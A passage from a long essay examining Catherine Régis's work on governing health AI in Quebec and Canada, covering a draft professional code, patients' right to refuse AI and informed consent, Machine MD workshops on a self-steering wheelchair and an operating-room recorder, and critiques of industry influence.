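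So the neuropsychologist switches the program off and uses pencil-and-paper tests, which is easy if he has time for them. But if the clinic has cut back on such tests and the wait is five months, statement 4 seems to let him offer the patient the wait, and she may feel she has no real choice. The survey grid was firmer. Under it, refusing AI should not compromise access to the services a patient's condition requires. One clinician probably can't promise that, because only the clinic or the health ministry can keep the older tests available, and the orders don't govern either. The grid does give the neuropsychologist some support if his managers insist on the program, since a professional who thinks a tool is against the patient's interest should be able to hold off using it or adapt its use.

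The scope of the right to refuse is also unclear. As worded, statement 4 covers any use of AI in care, but Laverdière and Régis are more cautious in their commentary. They compare it to a new right to receive care in person instead of by telehealth, and suggest that patients might refuse AI-based services that would deprive them of direct contact with a professional. Under that reading, the woman could refuse a program that replaced her interview, but perhaps not one that the neuropsychologist used alongside it. The broad version would be hard to apply once every scanner contains some AI, so an order that adopted the rule would probably have to narrow it.

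#### What she needs to know

A patient can't refuse a program she has never heard of. Statement 7 requires professionals to give patients enough information for free and informed consent. This includes the system's result, the professional's interpretation of it and any significant problem that arose. Laverdière and Régis took the core of this requirement from the French duty to inform, which dates from 2021. Their main change was to make the amount of information depend on the risk, as Quebec law does for drugs and surgery.

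This saves patients from pointless notices, but it is hard to reconcile with statement 4. If a tool seems low-risk, the professional may say little or nothing about it, and the patient has no chance to object. In the memory clinic, the recording avoids this problem because statement 2 requires the neuropsychologist to tell the patient about the data. If a program only read her existing file, she might never find out about it.

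The commentary, but not the statement itself, also proposes that professionals tell the patient when they depart substantially from the system's recommendation in a crucial decision.

#### Whether the program should be there at all

Except in research with proper ethical oversight, Statement 5 forbids using AI systems that lack a required approval or that are insufficiently tested on the general population or on particular groups. Doctors already had to avoid insufficiently tested treatments, so the useful addition is the reference to groups. If the company tested its program almost entirely on English speakers, the neuropsychologist shouldn't use it on a francophone patient, whether or not the patient refuses it and however good its average results.

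When a tool does not need a licence, Laverdière and Régis expect health professionals to check whether the scientific literature supports it. This may be the most valuable part of the code, because it covers hospital-built programs and decision aids that Health Canada does not review. It also gives busy clinicians a technical task, and they may find that the company has published nothing.

Statement 8 is partly a response to that kind of secrecy. Professionals who develop or use an AI system must make available to the authorities all the information needed to assess its safety and effectiveness. They must be objective about it in public, and they must not enter into any agreement that restricts these duties. Suppose the neuropsychologist notices that the program keeps flagging healthy francophones, but its licence forbids users to disclose errors. Statement 8 would bar him from agreeing to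 that clause, but it binds only professionals, and the clinic probably signed the licence.

Laverdière and Régis intend this statement to create a duty to report problems, which would help fill the gap in the federal reporting rules. But its wording only covers making information available, which a professional could read as a duty to answer when asked. A professional order that wants reports would do better to ask for them explicitly.

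#### Who answers for a mistake

Under statement 9, professionals must not try to evade their professional responsibility for the consequences of using an AI system. If another patient accepts the speech program and it wrongly clears him, the neuropsychologist can't use the program's being more or less automatic as a defense, and remains answerable for choosing it and interpreting its score. But Laverdière and Régis do not propose a new liability regime. Professionals who committed no fault, for example because the problem lay in the system's design, should not have to answer for the harm. Doctors and pharmacists already had a duty not to evade responsibility, so this statement adds less than any of the others.

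It also has no bearing on the woman who refused. If the neuropsychologist gives her the paper tests carelessly and misses her dementia, he has used no AI system, and the ordinary duty of care applies, which her refusal doesn't lower.

Laverdière and Régis raise the idea that the orders could adjust the rules on professional liability insurance to make compensation easier to get. This might do more for injured patients, though they accept that an insurance regulation probably couldn't create a true no-fault scheme.

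### Trusting professions to regulate themselves

Laverdière and Régis themselves raise the strongest objections to all this. If AI threatens a profession's income, its members, or even their order, may resist a system that would be good for the public. One can imagine the optometrists' order having to decide whether a program may screen for eye disease without an optometrist. The orders also have separate rules and very unequal resources, and they may face some of the largest technology companies in the world.

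Laverdière and Régis also warn against introducing rules too early, since ill-advised ones would be useless at best and at worst would get in the way of care or innovation. They therefore don't ask the orders to adopt all ten statements at once. They would begin with courses and guides, and turn to binding rules only if the existing ones proved insufficient. They also suggest involving citizens from different backgrounds, as the Montreal Declaration did. The working group consisted of researchers and the orders' delegates, which may partly explain why the survey contains so little about what patients want.

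Régis's reliance on self-regulation might seem odd, because she has also written about the limits of leaving AI to develop unchecked. In 2021 she and Lyse Langlois published a chapter on ethics charters, the statements of principle that companies and other bodies adopt for AI. In its abstract, in JusticIA's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021), they raise concerns about "uncontrolled development" and about a technology so powerful that people have no choice but to adapt to it. In an earlier article, Régis and Cécile Petitgand had called an ethics declaration a strong symbolic instrument that could guide politicians and legislators, which leaves the binding rules to others.

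An order's code is much closer to law than a company's charter is. A company can usually rewrite its charter when it becomes inconvenient, and a breach of the charter alone may bring only embarrassment. A nurse who breaches a code of conduct can face a disciplinary tribunal, and the government can step in if the order neglects its work. One can therefore distrust voluntary charters and still rely on the orders. Both still involve a conflict of interest, because insiders write rules that affect their own livelihoods, and how well the orders handle it depends a good deal on how closely the government watches them.

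### What the orders have done

Some of the documents most like the draft code came before it. In December 2021 the Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec, the professional orders' joint council, published *Pistes de réflexion pour un encadrement de l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), which sets out seven ethical principles, drawn mostly from the Montreal Declaration, and lists public trust, transparency and a right of refusal among the matters to regulate. The council thought existing and planned rules insufficient, but it accepted that an individual order might disagree and do nothing. In a March 2022 report, Corbett and Tchatchouang Wanko advised the council to provide clear rules on accountability and to guarantee the priority of human decisions. Régis and Laverdière sat on the expert committee for that report, and their code cites both documents. The influence ran from these documents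 to the code, or in both directions, since the council's 2021 document quotes Régis's article with Petitgand.

The Collège des médecins du Québec, the doctors' order, issued guidance in June 2024 titled *Pistes de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle*. The Collège acknowledged that its code of conduct did not specifically mention AI, and relied on the code's general duties. Doctors must not use insufficiently tested tools outside research, and they can't evade responsibility. A radiologist must review the scan before signing a report written by a program. The guidance closely matches the draft code.

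The Collège des médecins du Québec took a narrower view of consent. It says doctors generally don't need consent to use an AI system, because they are using the patient's information for her care, which is why they collected it. They do need consent if her data will be used to improve the system, or if they have to enter sensitive information about her. If she refuses to share her data, the doctor must adjust. The woman at the memory clinic would have a strong case for objecting to the recording, but a weaker one if she simply preferred a human being. The Collège still recommends telling patients what the system found and why the doctor is or isn't following it, and it doesn't mention a risk threshold.

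It also went further than the draft code on records, recommending that doctors note the name of the tool, its version if possible, and their reasons for departing from its recommendation. The survey grid had only included a question about whether patients should be able to find this information in their files. Such a note could decide a case in which a patient has to prove which version of a program misread her scan.

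The firmest rules concern AI scribes. The Collège des médecins du Québec's *Scribe et intelligence artificielle* (2026), which collects its advice from January 2025 to January 2026, requires doctors to discuss a scribe's purpose, benefits, risks and limits with the patient and get explicit consent before using it. A poster in the waiting room is not enough. A reminder is enough at later visits, but the Collège recommends asking again if the subject is more sensitive, for example when a patient who agreed during a diabetes check-up returns to talk about domestic violence. If a patient refuses, the doctor must not use the scribe. The Collège describes this openness as essential to trust between doctor and patient, which is close to the reasoning behind statement 4. Perhaps the Collège could be this strict because doctors can easily write the notes themselves.

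None of the Collège's guidance cites the draft code, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. The guidance and the draft code both rest on the same older duties in the doctors' code, and two groups applying those duties to the same software could easily have reached similar answers on their own.

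## Joint work with clinicians, patients and developers

The draft code was for clinicians, but since at least 2021 Régis has also worked with people who build AI systems, mainly through a project called Machine MD. Her co-leads include Colleen Flood, the computer scientist Anna Goldenberg, the privacy scholar Teresa Scassa and Devin Singh, an emergency doctor who also runs a health AI company. According to Queen's University, the project aims to produce policy options for governing health AI in Canada, drawing on case studies and comparisons with countries such as France and New Zealand. Its team includes lawyers, doctors, ethicists, engineers and a patient coordinator, Sylvain Bédard.

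### From workshops to case studies

The team and CIFAR began with two online workshops on law and science. At the first, in October 2020, Singh presented a program that orders tests such as X-rays for children in an emergency department before a doctor sees them. Da Silva (2021) explains in *IA et soins de santé* that its designers kept false positives rare so that few children would have unnecessary tests. The program therefore misses some children who need a test, but they wait for a doctor as they would have without it. The program was estimated to make care about 25% faster.

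The second workshop, in February 2021, was about how Health Canada should regulate medical devices that use AI. Two Health Canada officials and a lawyer from Microsoft took part, and Régis reported back for one of the three discussion groups. According to Da Silva (2021), in *AI & Health Care*, most of her group wanted the regulator to monitor devices throughout their life and examine riskier devices more closely. One proposal was for an expert group to tell both Health Canada and the professions' regulators how each device is meant to work. The group disagreed about devices trained on unrepresentative data. Some members thought keeping them off the market would protect equality, while others thought it would harm patients for whom the devices worked. The workshop as a whole reached no consensus on how to regulate AI devices.

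Machine MD then held five events in 2022 and 2023, each on a single technology. At each event, a developer presented a tool, legal scholars commented on privacy, consent and liability, and small groups discussed the same three subjects. Four of the tools were a system that predicts cardiac arrest in children, a "digital twin" (a computer model of a particular person), a recorder for operating rooms and a wheelchair that can steer itself. *Suicide Artificial Intelligence Prediction Heuristic* (Mercer, Nunnelley and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining tool, which scores public Twitter posts for signs of suicide risk such as loneliness and hopelessness. Régis co-authored the reports on all five events, including the one on digital twins, according to the University of Ottawa.

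### The wheelchair

A team at McGill University began the project around 2006 with an ordinary powered wheelchair. In 2013, the team tested whether the chair could navigate between shops in a Montreal mall. A laboratory at the Université de Sherbrooke took over in 2018. Its version has a wheel-speed sensor, two laser scanners, two depth cameras, a joystick and a touchscreen. The touchscreen helps people who find a joystick tiring or hard to control. The chair builds a floor map from the scanners and cameras and steers around obstacles.

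The developers have also tried a helmet that records brain activity. They could match some signals to commands such as "forward", but not accurately enough to drive the chair. They are now considering whether they could use the signals to slow the chair when the user is frightened. Another planned feature would recognize people, so that the chair could go around two people who are talking instead of between them.

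*The Intelligent Powered Wheelchair* (Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on the February 2023 workshop, which about 36 people attended. Régis joined the liability group. The report mostly summarizes each group's discussion without attributing points to individuals, so readers cannot tell which points were hers.

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis uses the finished wheelchair in Kingston, Ontario. The obvious danger is that it rolls into traffic or hits someone. But someone could also use its raw camera data to build an accurate 3D model of her apartment and everyone in it. A relative or caregiver could track when she last went to the fridge, and advertisers might want the helmet's record of her emotional reactions. Some wheelchair users have also told the developers that they fear losing abilities if they rely on the chair too much.

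The developers reduce the privacy risk by processing data on the chair, and they suggested that users might be able to turn off the mapping in sensitive places. But if a user switched it off before entering a bank, the staff might not believe her and could refuse to let her in.

#### Consent and liability

Tess Sheldon, a law professor, regarded the chair as a therapeutic or medical device, which would make informed consent necessary. Ontario law presumes that the woman can make her own decision, even if she rejects professional advice. Sheldon argued that the woman should be told about risks to her data as well as to her body. If she later lost the capacity to decide, someone else would have to decide for her based on her values and earlier wishes, but she may never have formed any wishes about a self-steering chair. The consent group wanted more discussion of how to help people make this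 decision themselves before anyone turns to a substitute decision-maker.

If the chair hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian would probably have to prove negligence. Lorian Hardcastle, who gave the talk on liability, thought that therapists who assessed and trained users faced little risk, since they could usually show that they had followed guidelines. A manufacturer might be liable for fitting the equipment to an unsuitable base, for example. If the woman was hurt after overriding a safety warning, a court might hold her partly responsible. Hardcastle found it hard to apply negligence law to software that keeps changing, and advised developers to build in as many backup safety features as possible. The liability group could not say who would pay for insurance, or whether insurance would play any part.

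The chair comes from Quebec, but these talks relied on Ontario statutes and the common law. A pedestrian hit in Sherbrooke could rely on the Civil Code's rules on safety defects instead. Policy options for the whole country would have to account for that difference.

A university study usually needs approval from a research ethics board, which may insist on proper consent, anonymized data and limits on sharing. If a company later sells the chair, it may add features or make money from users' data, and the board's approval does not cover either. Scassa identified this gap, which may be the most serious one. How well the current chair protects privacy depends largely on its developers' choices, and a buyer of the technology could make different ones.

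#### Whether the chair is medical

Participants kept returning to whether to call the chair a medical device. If the woman needs a health professional to prescribe it, someone has to explain its risks, and a public program might pay for it. But she may have to wait for an appointment, and she may wrongly assume that the professional has checked what happens to her data. If she can buy it like a scooter, she may get it sooner, but she would probably pay for it herself and agree to terms she has not read.

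The workshop did not settle this, partly because the label combines several questions that can be decided separately in law. For example, Health Canada licenses home blood-pressure monitors, and anyone can buy one in a pharmacy. Health Canada could likewise test the chair's safety without requiring a prescription, and a province could subsidize the chair either way.

The groups' proposals were sensible but general, and a legislature would still have to do most of the drafting. The groups wanted developers to be responsible for giving users and their care teams enough information, and thought regulation might be needed so that therapists and patients did not have to protect the data themselves. One participant suggested adding a technology expert to the care team. The consent group proposed asking what a chair should *not* record, and why, instead of listing everything it does record. It also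 favoured matching the consent process in research to the actual risk, because cautious ethics boards can exclude people with cognitive impairments and leave gaps in the data.

### The operating-room recorder

The OR Black Box records sound and video during surgery. Software and human analysts review the recordings for errors, distractions and good practice, and the surgical team gets feedback afterwards. Frank Rudzicz of Surgical Safety Technologies, one of the system's developers, presented it at the March 2022 workshop, which Davidson, Nunnelley and colleagues (2023) describe in *The OR Black Box*. Régis attended the workshop but did not join any of the small groups.

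The wheelchair's user can usually choose the device and benefits from it directly, whereas a hospital chooses the recorder and most of the benefit goes to later patients. Some hospitals already recorded patients unless the patients opted out. Participants thought patients would probably want to know about the recording, though consent law might not require hospitals to tell them if the recordings were used only for training and quality improvement.

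They also discussed what should happen to the recording if a surgeon makes a serious mistake. It could show an injured patient what went wrong. But many American states keep hospitals' internal quality reviews out of lawsuits, and staff may be more willing to work under cameras if they have that protection. The liability group, which included Rudzicz, argued that the recorder should remain a tool for learning and not for punishing error. That approach may well improve safety, but it also suits the company and its customers, and it could deprive an injured patient of her best evidence. The group also discussed no-fault compensation, which would make that evidence less important.

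### The 2025 article on ethics and law

Corfmat, Martineau and Régis wrote *High-reward, high-risk technologies* (2025), published in *BMC Medical Ethics*, to give health professionals an overview of the whole subject. They read the literature on the ethics and law of health AI, along with charters, guidelines and legislation, and grouped the most common issues into six categories, but they do not say how often each issue came up. The article is deliberately general and does not focus on any one country. It describes AIDA as a pending proposal, although the bill lapsed the month the article appeared.

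For each issue, the authors separate law from ethics. They describe law as the minimum everyone must respect or risk penalties, and ethics as reflection on whether one should do something the law may allow. The questions below paraphrase some of theirs.

| Issue | Ethical question | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | When do the benefits of sharing health data justify revealing it? | How can developers state their purpose in advance if they don't yet know which data will be useful? |
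| Autonomy | Can patients challenge advice that their doctor can't explain? | Does consent to care include consent to the use of AI? |
| Bias | Should a hospital introduce a system that may reproduce social inequality? | How can a patient prove discrimination by an opaque system? |
| Responsibility | Should doctors answer for errors they had no way to detect? | What would a reasonably diligent doctor know about the system? |
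| Evaluation | Is scientific validity enough to justify using a system? | Which products are medical devices, and who checks them as they change? |
| Work | Which tasks should people keep? | Could patients gain a right to treatment by an "AI doctor"? |

The distinction is most useful where the law requires little. A sleep tracker may need no licence, but a doctor still has to decide whether to recommend it. The distinction also helps with bias. Corfmat and colleagues cite a method that used past medical spending to measure patients' needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the method wrongly rated them as lower risk. A hospital that understood this would have good reason to reject the method even before anyone proved discrimination.

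The authors say that professionals must distinguish AI technologies "by their nature", but don't offer a classification. Their definition of AI, based on that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers systems from appointment chatbots to surgical robots. In practice, their discussion focuses on whether people can understand a system's reasoning, whether it keeps learning, how much it does without a human, and whether it is legally a medical device. A short checklist of these questions would have helped the clinicians they were writing for.

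#### Why doctors would need lawyers and ethicists

Corfmat and colleagues conclude that the development of reliable and trusted AI will be at risk unless health professionals work closely with ethicists and lawyers. They argue that clinicians will use these tools more and more but often know little about them. They cite a Canadian study in which more than half of health care students either did not know what AI was or thought it irrelevant to their field. Even a clinician who understands a tool may not recognize the legal or ethical problems it raises.

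They make three proposals:

- **Training:** Universities and employers should teach the technical, legal and ethical basics of AI.
- **Approval:** A committee of ethicists, engineers, health professionals, patients, administrators and a lawyer should assess each new system before an institution uses it.
- **Design:** Software should prompt users to think, for example by warning a doctor that a symptom she has entered is atypical and could strongly affect the result. Professionals should also have to report problems.

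This is plausible, but the article is theoretical and gives no example of a hospital where such a committee made AI safer. Making a program reliable also takes different work from making patients trust it. An ethicist may notice that the developers ignored a group of patients, and a lawyer may spot a bad contract, but someone still has to test the program on the hospital's own scans. If the committee skips that step, its approval could lead patients to trust a bad system, much as the wheelchair user might trust a therapist who had never looked at the company's data practices.

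### Who decides and who is bound

Workshop participants probably found it easier to disagree openly because, unlike a hospital committee, they didn't have to approve or reject anything. Corfmat and colleagues make the institution's administrators responsible for the approval process, but they don't say how the committee would vote or whether its patient members could block a purchase. An administrator under pressure to shorten waiting lists might well overrule an ethicist's doubts.

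A developer can agree with everything said at a workshop without changing anything. A committee has more leverage because the hospital can refuse to buy the product or can put conditions in the contract, as the 2022 brief advised. Corfmat and colleagues hope that companies will design products to meet the committee's criteria from the start. That might work for a company that depends on hospitals, but not for one that sells a fitness app directly to the public.

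A data trust could be another way to bind developers. According to Mercer and colleagues, the suicide-prediction project planned one in which trustees would control patients' data and no company would own or sell it. Depending on its terms, such a trust could keep protecting patients after a business took over the software, unlike approval from a research ethics board.

Patients had some part in these discussions, but evidence that they had much power is hard to find. Bédard joined the consent groups on the OR Black Box and on suicide prediction. The discussion group lists for the February 2021 workshop describe nobody as a patient. At the wheelchair workshop, participants insisted that users should have a say at every stage, and the developers had consulted some users early on. But Nunnelley and colleagues do not say how many wheelchair users attended or give an example of a user's objection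 changing the design. Régis has edited a book with Emmer De Albuquerque Green, *Patients, Power and AI*, which was in press in July 2026.

### The objection from industry influence

In *Portrait de l'intelligence artificielle en santé au Québec*, a study for the progressive Montreal research institute IRIS, Lavoie-Moore (2023) makes the broader criticism that health AI in Quebec serves the innovation industry first and the public health system second. Investors and funding bodies have already decided which products to develop by the time a hospital committee sees one.

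She built a database of 312 projects and organizations from public records and access-to-information requests. By her count, private research received $32 for every dollar that went to public research on health AI. The province had transferred more than $63 million to MEDTEQ, an industry consortium, but public information covered only two programs worth $8.68 million. Eight executives of companies funded by such consortia sat on the consortia's boards. She also found that health system workers had no place in the bodies that set the direction of innovation, although companies needed their expertise.

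The totals depend on what counts as AI. Lavoie-Moore included projects whose descriptions used terms such as "algorithms" or "predictive models", and she accepts she may have missed some. She wrote in 2023 that investment far exceeded what was justified by the evidence that the tools worked in real care. The technology has changed since, but her argument about who controls the money doesn't depend on that claim.

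Machine MD is open to a milder version of the same criticism. A MEDTEQ+ board member took part in the February 2021 workshop. Facebook supported CIFAR, which co-hosted the events, in its role leading Canada's AI strategy, and Joelle Pineau, who co-organized the first two workshops, worked at Facebook's AI laboratory as well as at McGill. None of this shows that industry shaped the conclusions. The group that included the MEDTEQ+ board member and Microsoft's lawyer openly debated regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. Da Silva reports that most of the group thought regulators needed industry's knowledge to write workable rules, but many also worried about capture.

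The best reply in Régis's work is in the 2025 article, which accepts part of the objection. Corfmat and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", in which companies publish ethical commitments that users can rarely check. They write that the use of ethical debate to serve large investment strategies calls for serious thought and then "action by public authorities". They therefore do not expect collaboration alone to control companies. The 2022 brief's advice on public contracts is consistent with this view.

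This answers the criticism that ethicists merely make companies look respectable, but not the criticism about funding. Lavoie-Moore wants the government to stop transferring money to funds that industry controls, to give health workers a say in what it finances, and to keep publicly supported innovations in the public domain. A committee of the kind Corfmat and colleagues propose could reject a poor program for reading scans, but it could not make anyone develop a better tool for home care if the money was going to specialized medicine, where Lavoie-Moore found it concentrated. Giving patients and health workers seats on the bodies that award the grants would address this problem more directly, and would be compatible with the 2025 article.
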